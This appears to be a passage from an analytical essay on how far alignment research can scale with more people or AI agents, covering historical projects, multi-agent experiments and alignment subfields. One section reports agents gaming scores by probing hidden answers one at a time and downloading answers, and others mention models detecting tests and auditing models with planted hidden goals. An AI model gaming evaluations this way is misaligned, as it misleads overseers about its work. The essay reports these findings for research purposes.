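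Production was harder to speed up. The programme aimed for 300 million doses, with the first by January 2021, but GAO reports that companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. Although the vaccines could succeed or fail independently, their makers needed many of the same supplies. With so many vaccines in development worldwide (more than 100 by June 2020, according to *Lessons from a crisis*), manufacturers waited four to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within one.

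### Mathematics in public

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group of mathematicians could solve a problem together in public comments. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that in noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, anyone who marks a fixed share of the squares, however small, must complete a line. Two mathematicians had proved it in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. After 37 days and about 800 substantial comments from 27 people, he announced that the group had probably found one. Gowers compared the collaboration to driving a car and ordinary research to pushing one, but nobody knows how long he would have needed alone.

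Two later Polymath projects show more clearly what a crowd can add. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. A Polymath group split his proof into parts that different people could improve separately, and everyone could see immediately how each improvement changed the bound. By the end of July they had cut the bound to 4,680. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that lowered it to 600, and the group used his idea to reach 246. The crowd improved both methods quickly, but each time it started from a method that one person had found.

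The other project, in 2010, tackled Paul Erdős's question of whether any endless sequence of +1s and −1s can stay balanced in a certain sense. It had a precise goal and some of the same mathematicians, but it stalled. Terence Tao solved the problem in 2015 using a step from the Polymath discussion and work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł that didn't exist in 2010.

### Two disappointments

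Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, translate and hold conversations. Researchers on loan from the country's electronics companies worked together at a new institute in Tokyo. They built what they had designed, including a machine with 512 processors and the programming languages to run it. But by 1992 cheaper ordinary computers could do most of the same work, and the new machines couldn't translate or converse usefully. The plan assumed that a computer would become intelligent if it could draw logical conclusions fast enough. More engineers would have made the machine faster, but the method would still have been wrong. Today's AI systems learn to translate and converse from enormous amounts of text instead.

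President Nixon began the War on Cancer in January 1971 by calling for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom", and in December he signed the National Cancer Act. By 1976 the National Cancer Institute's budget had more than tripled. Doctors learned to cure most cases of a few cancers, such as testicular cancer and childhood leukaemia, but the overall age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, in large part because people smoke less.

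Researchers in 1971 didn't know what made a cell cancerous. In 1976, Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus's group showed that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from a gene found in healthy cells. Later work showed that cancer is many diseases with different mutations, so there was no single cure to find. Progress was also slow to measure, because a trial may need five years to show whether patients live longer.

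### What separates the two groups?

| | Bomb | Genome | COVID-19 vaccines | Polymath, 2009 | Fifth Generation | War on Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear finish line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Parts people could test separately | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Time to learn if something worked | Months | Days or weeks | Months | Hours or days | Years | Years |
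| Theory ready at the start | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Being able to test parts separately didn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Japanese engineers could test each processor, and cancer researchers could test each drug, but good results on the parts didn't bring them close to the goal. The other three conditions all correlated with success, and six cases are too few to separate their effects. The theory probably mattered most. The HIV vaccine effort had as clear a goal as the COVID-19 one, and the 2010 Polymath project had as clear a goal and as quick feedback as the 2009 project. But the HIV effort and the 2010 project got stuck because each depended on a discovery that nobody had yet made.

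This condition is harder to apply in advance than hindsight suggests. Prominent cancer doctors in 1971 believed they were close to a cure, while the scientists Groves questioned were unsure by a factor of ten about the most basic quantity in their plan. Unlike the doctors, however, the bomb's designers could mostly name what they didn't know and measure it. For example, the chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that reactor-made plutonium might set itself off too early. Los Alamos learned how serious the problem was only by measuring samples from the reactor, and then had to fall back on its second design.

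### Does alignment meet the conditions?

Parts of alignment research can be tested separately. One group can test a method for detecting deception while another tests a training method, and both can get results on today's models within hours or days. But if Soares is right about a sharp left turn, which other researchers dispute, these tests measure the wrong thing, like the Fifth Generation engineers' tests of their machines' speed.

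Alignment researchers have no agreed test to show that an AI more capable than people will stay aligned, whereas everyone could agree on whether a bomb had exploded or a vaccine had prevented disease. The Manhattan Project could also test a complete plutonium bomb in an empty desert before using one, but a full test of an AI able to outmatch its developers might be as dangerous as releasing it. Alignment researchers may therefore have to rely on tests of weaker systems and separate parts.

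Researchers disagree most about whether the theory is ready. Those who think machine learning already provides a good enough framework see alignment as roughly where the atomic bomb project was in 1942, with many gaps that large teams know how to fill. If Soares is right, alignment is closer to cancer research in 1971. More money did help cancer research, including through the National Cancer Institute's support for Bishop and Varmus's work. But campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, and imatinib, the first widely successful drug designed to block the product of a specific cancer-causing mutation, didn't reach the market until 2001.

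## What happens when many AI agents work on one research problem?

AI agents allow something close to an experiment that nobody can run with people, such as repeating the War on Cancer with ten times as many scientists to see how much sooner imatinib arrives. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, writing code, running it and deciding what to try next. Experimenters can start as many identical copies as they can pay for, then compare one copy working for a month with 30 copies working for a day. The copies don't differ in talent or training as people do, so experimenters can vary the number of researchers and the time separately. Trammell suggested measuring his ceiling this way, and several groups have run such comparisons, mostly with fewer than 20 agents.

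### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the experiment closest to alignment. It concerns a problem people may face when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the laboratory version, a weak model stands in for people and labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that brings it to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

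For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. Together they recovered 0.97 of the gap in a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

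This comparison mixes several effects. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 110 hours, so the agents had roughly seven times as many working hours. The agents could also invent methods, while the people tuned existing ones. No single agent worked alone for 800 hours, or 33 days, so it is unclear how much time the other eight saved.

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But a training run in their study could take almost two hours. At that length, a thousand agents could complete thousands of runs in six hours, but only about three in sequence. The study's nine agents had five days, which gave them more time to use the results of earlier runs to plan later ones.

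The methods the agents found also worked less well in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems but only 0.47 on programming problems, and the second-best made performance on programming worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had adapted the method badly, but also said that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

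A follow-up had more success with larger models. Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

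Anthropic also compared Claude with 28 human safety researchers. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score. Claude's best method also did only 20% better than the best human one. The follow-up is good evidence that agents can do some alignment research quickly, but it doesn't compare large teams of agents with small ones.

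### Copies tend to have the same ideas

The April study compared two ways of starting a team. The nine agents that reached 0.97 each received a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Another nine received no suggestions and soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic reports that this second team recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had, which means less than 0.7.

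There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, nine copies of one model clearly don't choose their directions independently, and giving each a sentence of advice seems to have made their choices more independent. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues tried more detailed guidance by having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, but the list leaned heavily towards a few directions and the agents did much worse with it. In the follow-up study, 98% of the methods Claude proposed to reduce flattery used the same published technique. This did little harm where the technique worked, but a thousand copies could just as easily all choose one that fails.

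Agents also duplicate each other's work more literally. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents rewriting the software library libexpat in another programming language. Both added the same feature to the same code and got the same score. They then overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a coordinating agent gives each worker a different experiment. When they withheld these assignments, all three workers independently added the same feature in each of three runs. In one run, two workers later submitted files that were identical except for one label. Across four comparisons, withholding the assignments reduced average progress by 10% to 84%. The coordinator used less than 0.6% of the tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so it added far less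 overhead than the meetings Brooks worried about. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers without a hierarchy.

The evidence on sharing results is mixed. In one long run, Zhang and colleagues let workers read everyone's code and the full record of experiments, and the final program was about 20% slower than when each worker saw only its own task. In *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote fast programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared findings and had specialised roles wrote programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared findings but had no special roles. These ranges imply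 that in at least one case, sharing without roles produced slower programs than not sharing. This fits the computer models that Wu and O'Connor reviewed, in which communities that see every result can settle too early on the wrong method.

### The same work in less time

Zhang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether more workers can replace time. They allowed a billion tokens for making a small program run in as few processor cycles as possible, and divided the work among one, three, seven or 15 workers.

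| Workers | Hours taken | Speedup | Cycles after a quarter of the tokens | Cycles at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1 | 1,151 | 1,109 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 1,149 | 1,112 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 1,488 | 1,113 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 1,325 | 1,107 |

The final programs were almost equally good, and 15 workers finished in less than a day, while one worker took more than four. But that made them only 6.6 times as fast, and the last eight workers saved just three and a half hours. On four larger programming tasks, 15 workers were on average 7.3 times as fast as one. Their final scores were better on two tasks and worse on the other two. Most of these figures come from single runs, because each run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

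Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as a company, with a chief executive agent that can hire up to eight specialists. On 12 benchmarks, these companies scored about as well as a single agent that used the same number of tokens, in about a third of the calculated waiting time. The companies didn't help on programming benchmarks. Two other models, which lacked this training, did worse as companies than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, so cooperation seems to be a skill that agents have to learn.

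The best results for large numbers of agents come from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), in which agents entered 30 past machine-learning contests. The system keeps a pool of solutions and gives each free agent one of the better ones to improve, or two to combine. Scores are average percentile ranks, so a score of 60 means beating about 60% of a contest's entries, on average.

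| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, starting from scratch each time | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With the same total of 24 agent-hours, eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9 and one agent working for 24 hours scored 56.8. The difference is within the margin of error, so here more agents fully replaced time. The eight agents' lead grew to 7.5 points at 144 agent-hours, probably because a single agent is more likely to get stuck on one approach. But after the first day, four agents did about as well as eight, and eight agents that started from scratch each time hardly improved. The agents that started from scratch could use neither their colleagues' solutions nor their own earlier ones, so even in such parallel research, progress depended on building on previous results.

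If n agents work n^λ times as fast as one, these speedups give rough values for λ, the stacking exponent in the growth equation.

| Experiment | Agents | Speedup | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, small program | 15 | 6.6 | 0.70 |
| Zhang and colleagues, four larger tasks | 15 | 7.3 | 0.73 |
| Zarov and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | up to 9 | about 3 | about 0.5 |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, contests | 8 | about 8 or more | about 1 or more |

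The first three values are close to the 0.5 and 0.75 assumed earlier for human fields, but agents working on benchmarks may be a poor guide to people. A single exponent can also obscure a drop in the benefit of adding workers. On the small program, λ was about 0.85 between one worker and seven, but only 0.28 between seven and 15.

### A formula for agents and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for N agents working for t hours:

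score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1).

The formula reproduces the measured scores only with base-10 logarithms. For eight agents working for 24 hours, it gives g = 2.81 and a score of 73.8, slightly above the measured 71.8. It also gives the number of agents needed to reach 73.8 in less time.

| Time allowed | Agents needed | Total agent-hours |
|---|---|---|
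| 24 hours | 8 | 192 |
| 12 hours | 17 | about 200 |
| 6 hours | 47 | about 280 |
| 3 hours | 230 | about 690 |
| 1 hour | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Halving the time from 24 hours to 12 takes about twice as many agents and hardly any extra work in total, but going from three hours to one takes 130 times as many agents. The experiments used at most eight agents, so the lower rows are extrapolations. They are probably too optimistic, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula in which enough agents can get a perfect score in any time, however short. Trammell criticised the economists' equation for the same feature. The system used in the experiments lets a single program run for up to nine hours, and if a solution needs a training run that long, no number of agents can produce it in one hour.

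The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of agent-hours between more agents and more time when there is no deadline. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the total agent-hours, so with a hundred times as many agent-hours, ten times as many agents should work for ten times as long. Even in a system designed for parallel work, then, additional agent-hours are best used partly to run the agents for longer.

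### When do extra agents stop helping?

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four parallel agents at the same total cost. The parallel agents did better on three of four tasks. Their average score in a programming contest was 21% higher, but they did no better at training a small language model. Their contest score also levelled off, rising by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget.

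The agents seem to have been held back by their own history. As their sessions grew longer, they made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one. Letting agents see one another's solutions didn't prevent this. Deleting everything except the best solution and starting again with fresh agents helped. In one comparison, a team of four that had stalled gained 1.4% from 30 more attempts per agent when it kept its history, and 9.2% when it started afresh.

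This resembles Soares's picture, in which fields advance when newcomers replace people attached to old ideas, except that a new generation of agents takes moments instead of decades to create. If this also held for research that needs new concepts, agents could remove one of his main reasons for expecting a long wait. These tasks don't test whether it does, because agents can raise the score by improving familiar methods.

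Some work gets worse when a team divides it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total computation. Teams led by a coordinator did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where one agent could read the news while another read company filings. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than single agents at planning in the game Minecraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

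Teams also took between 58% and 515% more turns than single agents. Turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, close to the growth in Brooks's count of pairs. But Kim and colleagues used 2025 models with very small budgets, and each extra agent left less computation for the others. Someone with a deadline and plenty of money could give every agent a full budget. On a sequential task, extra agents would then be more likely to waste money than to make the result worse.

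Newer models may still gain little from working in teams. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming benchmark, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof

OpenAI has used far larger numbers of agents on a single problem. On 8 September 2026 it published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that under a smooth outside force the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that the agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that produced the final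 proof had about 10,000 agents working at once.

If all the agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in about 100 agent-years. One run can't show whether 1,000 agents would have needed 880 hours or only 100. But it does put a limit on serial depth, because the agents took less than four days to complete whatever chain of steps remained when they started. Mathematicians had studied the problem for decades. This is the strongest example so far of a large parallel effort producing a major theoretical result quickly.

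People dispute how much of the chain remained. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours leave out the time it took people to find the method, much as the 11 months for the COVID-19 vaccines leave out a decade of work on mRNA.

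If OpenAI is right, two groups independently reached the same method at nearly the same time, perhaps because its prerequisites had only recently become available. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up without outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

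### Why the score matters

A computer can check the formal proofs that OpenAI's agents wrote, an advantage most researchers lack. Wrong proofs therefore don't mislead anyone for long, even when ten thousand agents are producing them. Nearly all the other experiments also used tasks that a program can score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test goals that are vague or slow to evaluate, and Anthropic calls its April problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

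Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested how unreliable scoring affects their system. Normally, a separate program scores each solution on hidden data. When the agents measured and reported their own results instead, eight agents averaged 56.8 after 24 hours, the same score one agent achieved with reliable scoring. After 72 hours, their average had fallen to 56.3. The system kept building on bad solutions that looked good because of lucky data splits or faulty scoring code.

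Agents may also find ways to raise a score without solving the problem. In the April study, some worked out the hidden correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. In another test, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents beat the best published results on 11 of 20 research tasks, but a manual check found problems with five of the 11, including one case in which an agent had downloaded the answers.

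If people have to check the agents' work, their time could become the new limit on progress. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good evaluations. They found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. A few people may therefore be able to supervise many agents, as long as people can still understand the agents' ideas.

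A company's ordinary research is a broader test, since it includes many tasks that, like most alignment problems, no program can score. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) says the company's internal measures didn't show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development. A shortage of computing power or people to review results could also explain this, so it isn't clear how much the lack of automatic scores matters.

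## Which kinds of alignment research can use more people?

A score helps human newcomers as well as AI agents, because they can see whether their work is any good without asking an expert. Four tests give a rough idea of how many more people an area of alignment research could use:

- Can people do separate pieces of the work without waiting for one another?
- Can they check a result within days or weeks?
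- Do researchers agree on what counts as success?
- Can a newcomer manage with little guidance from senior researchers?

None of these tests measures whether an area is important. An area could pass all four and still do nothing to help control an AI more capable than people.

The staff and output figures in this table come from *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* and cover the year to November 2025. The other columns are judgements.

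| Area | Full-time staff | Papers and posts | Separate pieces | Quick checks | Agreed measure | Guidance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | over 100 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Little |
| Alignment auditing | no estimate | no count | Yes | Yes | Proposed | Some |
| Sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 | Yes | Yes | Only indirect ones | Some |
| Training methods | over 500 | 18 | Partly | Yes | Partly | A lot |
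| Heuristic arguments | 1–10 | 5 | Partly | No | Yes | A lot |
| Agent foundations | no estimate | 10 | Partly | No | No | A lot |

The staff figures are guesses from public information. According to its *Methodology* page, the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write a paper about. So it probably undercounts the areas that do worst on the four tests.

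### Attacking and testing models

Red-teamers attack AI models to make them misbehave, or train bad behaviour into a model to see what happens. A hundred people can try a hundred attacks on the same model, and each can usually see quickly whether an attack worked. The review lists more work on red-teaming than on any other agenda, and another 34 papers and posts on testing what models can do, which more than 100 people also work on.

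The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), put the number of red-teaming staff at only 10 to 50. The compilers searched harder in 2025, so the real growth is uncertain, but the area evidently took in many people without running out of work for them.

It is less clear how much safer their work makes future systems. A list of successful attacks doesn't show how many others remain, and someone still has to fix the faults that testers find. The 2024 edition warned that developers would probably train their models on public alignment tests, which would soon make the tests meaningless. The 2025 edition lists the criticism that models often detect when someone is testing them. Both problems mean testers have to keep inventing new tests, but they also make each test less informative.

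### Samuel Marks's score for auditing

Alignment auditors investigate models for hidden goals and bad habits, such as flattering users or cheating on tasks. Samuel Marks of Anthropic argued in 2025 that auditing could become a "numbers-go-up" field, where researchers can measure progress. People who design neural networks, for example, can all check whether a new design predicts text better for the same amount of computing power. Alignment researchers usually have no such measure, and Marks wrote that "we don't know what we're doing or how to tell if it's working".

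His proposed number comes from a game in which one team secretly trains a bad goal into a model and an auditor tries to find out what it is. A human auditor can play only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. Marks's team built AI agents that can repeat the audit as often as researchers like, so researchers can measure how much a new tool helps. Suppose agents find the hidden goal in 40% of audits, and in 60% when they have a tool that shows what changed inside the model during its latest training. The tool's inventor then has evidence that it works, and doesn't need a famous researcher to vouch for it.

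Marks admitted that the score wasn't ready. His team had only one high-quality model for open-ended audits, which had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work. He guessed that he could make another as good in 1.5 to 3 months. Different people can build such models at the same time, so this work could use more researchers, provided they have experience training language models and a detailed idea of how a dangerous one might behave. Marks also wanted models whose faults nobody had planted, because tools that find only planted faults could give false confidence.

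Several people disagreed with Marks. One thought a bad measure is worse than none. This critic said that if physicists after Galileo had picked a number and tried to improve it, they would have lost most of the later progress, because they couldn't have known which numbers were important. The critic wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than improve a score somebody else had designed. Marks agreed about bad measures but thought his was a good one.

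Another commenter would hesitate to trust a new model even if the auditors had found every planted fault, because a capable AI might hide its goals in a way nobody knows how to look for. This is a serious objection to using the score as proof of safety, but a weaker one to using it to compare tools, since a tool that can't find a planted goal is unlikely to find one that arose by accident.

A third commenter expected most tools to find a given fault either almost always or almost never. If so, researchers would learn little from raising a score from 50% to 60%, and would do better to look for faults that no existing tool can find. Many people could still divide this work effectively, but their progress would look less like a steady rise in one score.

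### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability offers the best-documented case of many people testing one idea. After two groups reported success with sparse autoencoders in the autumn of 2023, the method spread quickly. Developers train these networks to describe a model's internal activity with only a few features, by making this sum as small as possible:

reconstruction error + λ × (penalty for using many features).

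The reconstruction error is how far the description is from the real activity, and λ sets how strongly the training favours short descriptions. Researchers can measure both parts automatically, so anyone with enough computing power could design a new kind of autoencoder and test whether it described the activity more accurately with the same number of features.

Many people worked on sparse autoencoders. In 2024, one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team was to make them work on larger models. That year, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Google DeepMind also released a large set of trained autoencoders, so newcomers could study them without paying to train their own. The 2024 edition of the review estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on the method, and the 2025 edition raised the estimate to between 50 and 100.

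Nobody had a list of the model's true features to compare with the autoencoder's list, so it was unclear whether better reconstruction meant a better understanding of the model. In early 2025, two groups tested this by using the autoencoders for a practical task and comparing them with simpler methods.

One comparison came from Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, two fellows at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes their work with "probes", simple classifiers that read some fact from a model's internal activity, such as whether a news headline appeared on the front page. They collected 113 datasets. For each, they chose the best ordinary probe, then tested whether adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to the choices improved the result. They also tried conditions in which they expected autoencoders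 to do well, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, but the autoencoders gave no advantage in any of them.

Promising results kept disappearing when the two researchers made the comparison fairer. When they let autoencoder probes use a whole text instead of its last word or word fragment, the probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% against an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text. Newer autoencoders scored higher than older ones on reconstruction but were not significantly better at these tasks. Their conference paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also reports that simple methods could find errors in the data, which had at first looked like a special strength of autoencoders.

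Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the other comparison at Google DeepMind. They wanted to detect users asking for help with something harmful, including users who disguised the request with a kind of trick the detector hadn't seen in training. An ordinary probe did this almost perfectly. A probe that used only one autoencoder feature couldn't learn the training examples. One that used about 20 features could learn them, but did clearly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

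In March 2025 the team announced that it would deprioritize basic research on sparse autoencoders. It still thought they were useful for exploring strange behaviour and finding faults in data, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

### Did the extra people help?

About 18 months passed between the first results and that decision, or roughly 15 to 75 researcher-years at 10 to 50 full-time staff. Much of that effort went into improving scores that turned out to be poor guides to usefulness, as Marks's critic would have predicted. The decisive comparisons were quite small projects that relied on ordinary probes already in common use. Researchers could probably have made a similar comparison sooner if more of them had asked whether the new method beat the old one, although both groups relied on autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released in 2024.

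But the larger field did help in one way. Smith and colleagues write that they wouldn't have changed their plans because of their own result alone, but other groups had found similar problems at about the same time, both with probes and with attempts to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. A single group would have needed longer to try all these uses, and might have blamed a failure on its own mistakes.

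A commenter on the MATS project argued that even a perfect autoencoder might have failed the test, because some tasks may depend on a combination of many features, while the probes could use only 16 or 128. They thought autoencoders were mainly for discovering things nobody knew to look for, which a test with known answers can't measure. Someone replied that the results would hardly matter to people who wanted autoencoders only for discovery, but were still bad news for people who had hoped for more.

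Later studies found further problems with the usual scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many cases, autoencoders scored about as well on models with random weights as on trained models, although a random model has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

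Research on the method continued anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and dates 66 of them to 2026. It finds that the method's value depends heavily on the task and on what researchers compare it with. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and the autoencoder version scored 42.3, though the two versions also intervened at different points in the model. Researchers have reported improvements on some other tasks, such as searching text in several languages. The new studies don't show that Google DeepMind was wrong, since people can keep publishing on a method for years after it has stopped looking like a breakthrough.

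Google DeepMind's team has since changed how it chooses projects. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team now checks its work on measurable tasks connected to a safety goal, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude detects that it is being tested, where a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex ones. The new approach should make it easier for newcomers to see whether they are making progress, but it could repeat the mistake of 2024 if the tasks are poor substitutes for the safety goal.

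### Training models to have good values

Most AI companies align their models mainly by training them on examples or ratings of good behaviour. Some also train them to follow long written descriptions of the values they want, or try to give them a consistent character. The review estimates that more than 500 people do this kind of training, by far its largest figure, though the 2024 edition gave a figure of over 1,000. Both numbers are rough guesses, so the drop probably doesn't mean that hundreds of people left.

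Training methods are quick to test on today's models, and AI agents can already reduce some kinds of misbehaviour that a test can score. The work is harder to divide inside a company, because every change affects the same model. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that people who build safety methods into a company's products must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions, coding or getting facts right. The jobs require senior engineering skills, and outsiders can't practise the work because it exists only inside the leading companies, which mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

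More people could therefore help with experiments on smaller models outside the companies, but many would struggle to get a job applying the results. Researchers also have no agreed way to tell whether a model has good values or has only learned to pass the tests. One assumption the review lists behind this work is that training a model to do what people want will also stop it from doing what they don't want.

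### Theory

Theoretical agendas employ few people. The review lists nine, with 65 papers and posts among them, and gives staff estimates for eight, which total 14 to 73 people and may count some people twice. One agenda, which aims at a complete mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has three people.

Agent foundations fails most of the tests. Its researchers are still trying to define basic ideas such as goals and agency, and a newcomer may need years to learn what others have tried. Several people can pursue different definitions at the same time, but finding out whether any of them is useful may take a long time.

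Heuristic arguments are a partial exception. Researchers here want to explain mathematically why a network behaves as it does, then use the explanation to predict things it does very rarely. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses, testers who try a million prompts have about a 99.9% chance of never seeing it. The researchers are currently trying to develop a method whose predictions are provably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling the model's behaviour. That gives them an agreed measure of success, which is unusual for theory. The mathematics is still hard, though, and no more than about ten people work on the agenda.

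When the field grew in the early 2020s, newcomers rarely started new theoretical agendas. One participant in an online discussion from that time saw many new research groups but "basically no new agendas", and thought most of the new work was on near-term problems or on looking inside models. Someone else suggested that people naturally join existing agendas because alignment is so hard. If they are right, theory won't gain much from general growth, and funders would have to pay people specifically to try new directions. These people could work independently, so they would need less coordination, but someone would still have to judge which of them to fund.

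### How mentors limit growth

An April 2026 survey of posts and documents about hiring in AI safety estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, turning away many programmers and scientists. The survey finds no shortage of promising juniors, but a severe shortage of senior researchers and research managers to supervise them.

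MATS heard the same complaint in its interviews. A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organisations look for recruits who need almost no supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, because a bad hire would take up mentoring time they can't spare. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 jobs advertised by eight AI safety organisations on one day in June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. The sample is small and leaves out the large AI companies, but the figures fit what the managers told MATS.

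Suppose the field has 200 mentors who can each spare five hours a week, and a newcomer needs two and a half hours of mentoring a week for a year. Each mentor can then train two people a year. Suppose also that a quarter of newcomers can become mentors five years after they start.

| Year | Mentors | Newcomers trained that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 200 | 400 |
| 6 | 300 | 600 |
| 8 | 500 | 1,000 |
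| 10 | 700 | 1,400 |

In its first five years, this field trains 2,000 people in total, no more than the fellowships expect to produce in 2026 alone. Ten times as many applicants would not raise that total. Growth is rapid after year five, but that helps little if the deadline is in year six. Training mentors is a step with a minimum duration, like those in the examples of parallel teams, and money does little to shorten it.

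Research managers could relieve the shortage sooner. MATS employs them to guide and coordinate its fellows, while the mentors concentrate on the research. If managers took over an hour and a half of each newcomer's weekly supervision, the 200 mentors could train 1,000 people a year from the start. A manager with 30 hours a week could support 20 newcomers, so the field would need 50 managers. Without them, it would need 300 more mentors to train as many people. These numbers are invented. The April survey also notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so more people should be able to do the job.

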